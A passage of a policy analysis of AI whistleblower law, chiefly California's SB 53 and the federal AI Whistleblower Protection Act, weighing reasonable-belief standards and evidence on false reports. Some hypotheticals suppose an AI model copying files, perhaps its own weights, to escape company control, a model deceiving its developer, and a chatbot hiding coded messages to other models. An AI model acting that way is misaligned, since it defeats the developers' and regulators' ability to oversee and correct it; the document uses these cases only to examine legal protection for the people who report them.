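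Some people who favor strong protection worry that legislators will treat it as a substitute for regulating AI. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who has represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, makes this argument in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025). She testified for Colorado's AI whistleblower bill, but thinks it unfair and possibly dangerous to make individual workers the only check on an industry with so much money at stake. Her objection doesn't support requiring proof, because workers could prove fewer violations if there were fewer rules to break. Bullock and Arnold expect whistleblowers to remain useful however much regulators can find out for themselves. They point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a heavily regulated industry and has still paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since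 2012.

### Does easier protection produce more false reports?

Economists have long expected whistleblower protection to involve a tradeoff. In a survey of the literature, Bigus and Momsen (2023) conclude that protection reduces the harm whistleblowers suffer but may also encourage meritless claims. Mechtenberg and her colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 600 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg.

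Participants played in groups of four. An employer chose whether to misbehave, which earned her money at the expense of a bystander. An employee, who knew what the employer had done, chose whether to report her. A prosecutor, who saw only whether the employee had made a report, decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee unless the rules protected him. Half of the employees were low performers whom the employer would profit by replacing, so they had a reason to seek protection even when she had done nothing wrong.

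| Outcome | No protection | Any report protects | Report protects only if an investigation finds misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| High performers who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Low performers who reported real misbehavior | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| High performers who reported real misbehavior | 64% | 89% | 80% |
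| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protecting every report brought more misbehavior to light, but it also brought many more lies. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors responded by investigating fewer of them. Employers misbehaved about as often as they did with no protection. If real regulators reacted the same way, an honest AI evaluator could keep her job and still find that nobody acted on her warning.

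These numbers are weaker evidence about the reasonable belief standard than they appear. Mechtenberg and colleagues meant the middle column to represent laws like Sarbanes-Oxley, but they assumed that every report would pass as reasonable, so nobody could lose protection for making a baseless one. Employees also always knew the truth, so every false report was a lie, and the experiment included none of the honest mistakes that the standard exists to protect.

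The stricter rule had an advantage in the laboratory that it would lack in practice, because investigations there were immediate and never wrong. When the economists made investigators miss 30% of real misbehavior, employers misbehaved more often and truthful reporting fell slightly, though the fall could have been due to chance. The economists did not recommend the stricter rule as policy, partly because a real worker may have to wait years for a finding. They cite the case of a German geriatric nurse whose employer dismissed her after she correctly reported its misconduct. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

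American complaint statistics show how often workers win retaliation cases, not how often their reports are baseless. The Labor Department's inspector general examined retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws for the year to October 2009. Investigators had found merit in only 2% of cases, while 77% were dismissed or withdrawn, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. But a worker can be right about a fraud and still lose because she filed late or could not link her firing to her report. The inspector general also found that about 80% of the investigations fell short on at least one essential step, so the 2% is a poor guide to how many workers deserved to win.

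The number of cases gives some indication of the burden on employers. The Labor Department completed 163 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in the 2018 fiscal year and 114 in 2023, according to OSHA, the department's agency that investigates them. Those are small numbers for a law that covers publicly traded companies nationwide, and they don't suggest that claims are increasing. They exclude disputes that companies settled before anyone complained to the department, and they don't show what each case cost.

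Beri and Baker studied 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of them, and whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43–57%. (The ranges allow for cases where the facts were unclear.) At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, and at least 33% seemed to bear a grudge. The sample contains only successful whistleblowers, so many people with grudges were also right, which is a reason not to test motives.

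For the same reason, the sample can't show how often whistleblowers are wrong. We can also learn little from it about workers with partial evidence, who most need a belief standard, because at least 90% of the whistleblowers in it knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Its 30 cases are famous ones and may not resemble ordinary cases.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) come closer to measuring what happens in real workplaces when workers have less to lose by speaking up. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. At least some of the additional complaints were probably sound, but false complaints may have increased too. Benefits also differ from a legal test because a worker receives them whether or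 not anyone considers her belief reasonable.

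## Whether the test leaves too many AI workers unprotected

Most campaigners for stronger protection accept reasonable belief as the standard. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps employees of AI companies raise concerns, counts it among the federal bill's strengths, but AIWI and several other critics object to what the worker must reasonably believe. Under SB 53, a covered employee who reports a danger needs grounds for thinking that a catastrophe is possible, while under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker needs grounds for thinking that the company has handled the danger badly.

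### Estimating a catastrophe

SB 53 as introduced set its threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a commentary on that draft, asked what would happen to a researcher who had reasonable cause to believe only that the damage could reach $500 million. She might be unable to tell a $500 million risk from a $1 billion one, because something that ends in catastrophe may at first just "look odd". The legislature later cut the casualty threshold to 50 but kept the dollar figure. The enacted danger clause would not protect her if her estimate never went above $500 million and she had no reason to fear mass casualties.

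In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI calls catastrophic risk a "difficult-to-calculate bar" and expects it to deter people from reporting. It adds that the law's wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives expert help in growing a dangerous pathogen. Suppose she also thinks that a release would most likely harm about ten people, but has a 5% chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50, which is the statute's threshold. Her best guess is far below that threshold, but the definition covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of passing it, and a 5% risk may well be material. She must also allow for the chance that nobody tries to release the pathogen. If she thinks the chance of a release is 2%, the overall risk falls to 0.1%, and the statute does not specify whether a risk that small is material.

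The 49-death example is therefore less troubling than it sounds. Few dangers could kill 49 people but no more, and a worker with good reason to fear 49 deaths usually has some reason to fear 51. The limits on how the harm must happen exclude more dangers than the death threshold does. LawAI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times and still fall outside the definition, because no single incident would pass the threshold. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who prefers the federal bill, gives the example of an employee who reports that a chatbot makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the report, but that the danger would be substantial and specific enough for the federal bill.

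Under SB 53, a worker need only show reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material. Some critics overstate this burden. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, writes that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk actually is foreseeable and material. Luskin is more convincing about litigation, where employers tend to fight over qualifying phrases. SB 53's definition contains many of them, and each gives the company another chance to argue that the worker had no grounds for her belief.

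An employee can sometimes avoid the estimate by reporting a breach of the law instead. Frontier developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As LawAI notes, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that her company missed the deadline can report the breach under section 1102.5, whatever her job. But most of the incidents on SB 53's list involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone who wants to warn of a disaster before any harm has happened will usually have to rely on the danger clause.

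### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths, but its danger clause covers only a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, AIWI, July 2026) recommends deleting the quoted words. Workers could then report the danger itself, as federal employees can.

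They argue that the clause creates a "double evidentiary burden" because the worker must establish both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and federal whistleblower law has no settled meaning for the term, so they expect courts to take years to work one out. Meanwhile, an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic", and claim that the worker had nothing to report.

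Part of this argument is inconsistent with the text of the bill. The words "reasonably believes" apply to the response as well as the danger, because both are part of the definition of an AI violation. The worker therefore does not have to prove that the response was inadequate. To defeat her claim on the ground that it responded, the company would have to show that, given what she knew or could easily have found out, no reasonable person could have thought the response inadequate.

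But she still needs grounds for two beliefs, one about the danger and one about the response to it. If a court is 90% likely to accept her grounds for the first and 70% likely to accept her grounds for the second, and the two questions are independent, her chance of protection is 63%. The second belief is also harder to support, because she may have run the test that revealed the danger, but managers decide how to respond and may not tell her.

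If an employer quietly fixes the problem and a worker reports that it was ignored, she has a fair claim as long as she had no easy way to learn of the fix. If the employer tells her about the fix and she considers it too weak, the case depends on what "appropriately" means. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a competent researcher could call a filter inadequate when it blocks nine in ten dangerous requests.

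A worker who has just discovered a danger has a different problem. Suppose an engineer finds that a model can disable a hospital's backup power, and she tells her manager within the hour. Nobody else knew about the danger, so the company hasn't failed to respond to it. If the manager fires her that afternoon for causing trouble, a literal reading of the bill leaves her unprotected, although she did what most companies would want. She could argue that she reasonably expected the company to mishandle the danger, relying on the Labor Department's view that a corporate whistleblower may report a violation that is likely to happen, but that view does not bind the federal courts.

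The clause has some merit, although Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in it and suggest that it may have been an innocent drafting choice. AI companies routinely look for dangerous abilities in their models and sometimes find them. Without the clause, an employee could send Congress the details of a hazard that the company had found, disclosed to regulators and contained. The clause requires her report to concern mismanagement, which is what regulators most need to know about.

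LawAI welcomed the clause in 2025, but it was comparing the bill with California law at the time. Gitau and colleagues compare it with the stronger rule for federal employees. Congress could address most of both concerns by protecting any internal report of danger and requiring a belief about the response only for reports to outsiders.

### SB 53's two belief standards

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A covered employee needs only good faith to use it, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI lists this mismatch among the law's weaknesses. The channel itself is fairly strong, because the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter.

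For example, an evaluator reading the records of a long test might see that in three of forty runs, the model copied files to a folder it had no reason to use. She has a strong feeling that it was preparing to escape the company's control. She has not checked whether the files mattered, and a bug could explain all three runs. She reports her suspicion through the channel that evening, which she is entitled to do because she is sincere.

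The report omits her name, but she was the only person working on that test, so her manager guesses that she wrote it and fires her. Three oddly placed sets of files are weak evidence of a catastrophic risk, so she will probably fail to show reasonable cause and lose her claim under SB 53. Section 1102.5 doesn't help her either, because she did not report a violation of law.

She could argue that a right to use the channel is worthless if the company can fire her for using it, and that the act requires courts to construe it liberally. But the legislature used both phrases in the same section, and judges usually assume that different words have different meanings. The Second Circuit relied on a similar contrast between statutes when it refused to read "reasonably" into the railroad act. She may have a better chance under California's judge-made common law, which allows employees to sue over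 firings that violate public policy. Luskin and Gantt both mention this claim as an alternative to the statute. She would have to persuade a court that firing people for using a channel the state required violates public policy.

If she had spent another day on the records and found that the files were the model's own weights, she would have a much better case. The law in effect gives her a reason to wait, although anonymous channels are meant to collect early, uncertain warnings.

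Workers could easily miss the difference between the two standards. *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, says the retaliation ban covers employees who report a "good-faith belief". An evaluator who relied on it would think her hunch was enough to protect her. SB 53 requires developers either to notify covered employees of their rights at least once a year or to display a notice in the workplace, so a clear notice could correct the mistake.

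### Lowering the belief standard instead

In its commentary on the draft of SB 53, AIWI asked the legislature to go further than reasonable cause and protect every report made in good faith. That rule would have protected the evaluator who reported three odd test runs. It would also protect an engineer who decides that a chatbot's poems contain coded instructions to other models, and who keeps reporting this to the Attorney General after colleagues have shown him how the poems came about. His employer would have to keep him unless it could prove that it would have fired him anyway or persuade a court that he was lying.

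Requiring only honest belief also would not help the researcher who expects $500 million in damage, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover the danger she believes in. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, would keep the reasonable belief standard and change the definition. They prefer New York's wording, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety without a list of causes or a minimum number of deaths. Both also worked on AIWI's analysis of the federal bill, so the two documents are not independent support for the same view.

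European laws address the other meaning of good faith, a proper motive. Britain once required a proper motive for most protected disclosures. Under the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, a worker who reports in bad faith can still win her case, but the employment tribunal may reduce her compensation by up to 25%. The same act added a requirement that she reasonably believe her disclosure is in the public interest, as well as reasonably believing that it tends to show wrongdoing or danger. A worker inside a company can judge the public interest more easily than whether managers have responded appropriately, because she doesn't need to know what they did in private.

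The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires a worker to have reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true at the time of the report and that it falls within the directive's scope. It treats her motive as irrelevant. A similar rule on scope in California could help an employee who made an understandable mistake about which dangers SB 53 covers. Neither the rule on scope nor the rule on motive would protect the evaluator, because nobody doubts her motives and she lacks reasonable grounds for her belief.

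### When researchers disagree

Reasonableness is easiest to judge in a field with settled methods, which AI safety testing lacks. A court may have to decide whether a worker's belief was reasonable when experts disagree about it.

Suppose five qualified researchers look at an AI worker's results and two share her view for sound reasons. She should pass a test based on what a reasonable person *could* believe, which is the standard for federal employees. But if the test is what a reasonable person *would* believe, the company can call the other three as witnesses and argue that she fails. Ganz and Koch's wording, that a person of similar expertise "would believe the same", could therefore exclude many of the workers they want to protect. "Could" is the safer wording in a field with this much disagreement.

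Agreement among colleagues isn't enough by itself, as the Federal Circuit's rejection of John White's claim against the Air Force shows. The worker needs evidence that a judge can follow. It would help to have a dated note recording the test, its settings, the result and why she thought the result dangerous. The note would ideally include the strongest objection she had heard and her answer to it, since a court may expect her to have considered facts she could easily have learned. For a report under the federal bill, she would also want a record of when she told her managers and what they did.

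A worker's best evidence may be the company's own documents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If that framework lists a certain test result as a warning sign and the model produces that result, the company will struggle to argue that her concern was unreasonable. She can usually cite the result without copying model weights or other trade secrets, and copying them could put her protection at risk.

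An outside opinion may also help. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. If an expert shares the worker's concern, it is easier to show that a reasonable person could hold it, though the expert will know only what the worker was free to describe. If the expert disagrees, the worker will need more than her first impression to answer the objection.

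Evaluators may also have trouble claiming protection because raising concerns is their job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that an evaluator who wrote an alarming memo was "merely doing their job" and made no protected disclosure. They want statutes to rule that argument out. Until a statute does, an evaluator would be wise to say in her report that she believes the danger is serious and why.

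### The case for narrow drafting

The main argument for SB 53's limits on who can report a danger, which LawAI gives, is that employees responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be best able to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. A high threshold may also stop minor complaints from burying the serious ones, particularly if the Attorney General's office has few people who understand AI.

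AIWI doubts that there would be many complaints. It estimated that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people work in positions from which they could report the dangers covered by the draft of SB 53. A lower threshold would therefore have fairly small drawbacks in California. This reasoning applies less well to the federal bill, which covers workers at almost any business that uses AI.

The argument from expertise also counts against the narrow texts, because they can exclude outside evaluators, who may have better grounds for their beliefs than almost anyone inside an AI company. These companies often let outside organizations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. SB 53 protects only employees, and the federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Gitau and colleagues conclude that an outside evaluator would have no protection if a developer retaliated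 against her. They propose covering anyone who has access to a private AI system or related safety information under a written agreement.

Limits on what workers may report also protect trade secrets by giving workers fewer occasions to reveal them. Gantt accepts that legislators must weigh this interest but thinks the federal bill protects it well enough. SB 53 already restricts who may receive a report, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The casualty threshold probably adds little to these safeguards, because a report about a risk to 60 people can contain the same technical details as one about a risk to 40.

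Narrow bills may also be easier to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which protected more workers and didn't limit reports to dangers arising from a single incident. He signed SB 53 a year later. A California State Assembly committee analysis says that SB 53 was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", for example by dropping a requirement for independent audits. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also reduced the number of people eligible for whistleblower protection. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

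That history doesn't show that the whistleblower section had to be narrow. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 concerned how it regulated models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics took part in the talks that led to SB 53's amendments. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said shortly afterwards that he couldn't recall many of the details. In Congress, the broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act had sponsors from both parties but did not get out of committee in its first year.

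### The first figures under SB 53

California's *SB 53* will provide some evidence. It requires the Attorney General, from January 1, 2027, to publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. There may be few such reports whatever the effect of the threshold, because LawAI could identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, from public information in January 2026.

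The figures will also leave out the employees who matter most to this dispute. The statute does not require the Attorney General to count those who used only the internal channel, or who kept quiet because they thought they couldn't estimate the damage. A low total could mean that companies are behaving well, that workers are afraid, or that few workers think their evidence meets the test. Telling these apart would require a survey of workers.

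The same statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "covered employee", so the annual review need not consider whether either definition leaves out too many workers.
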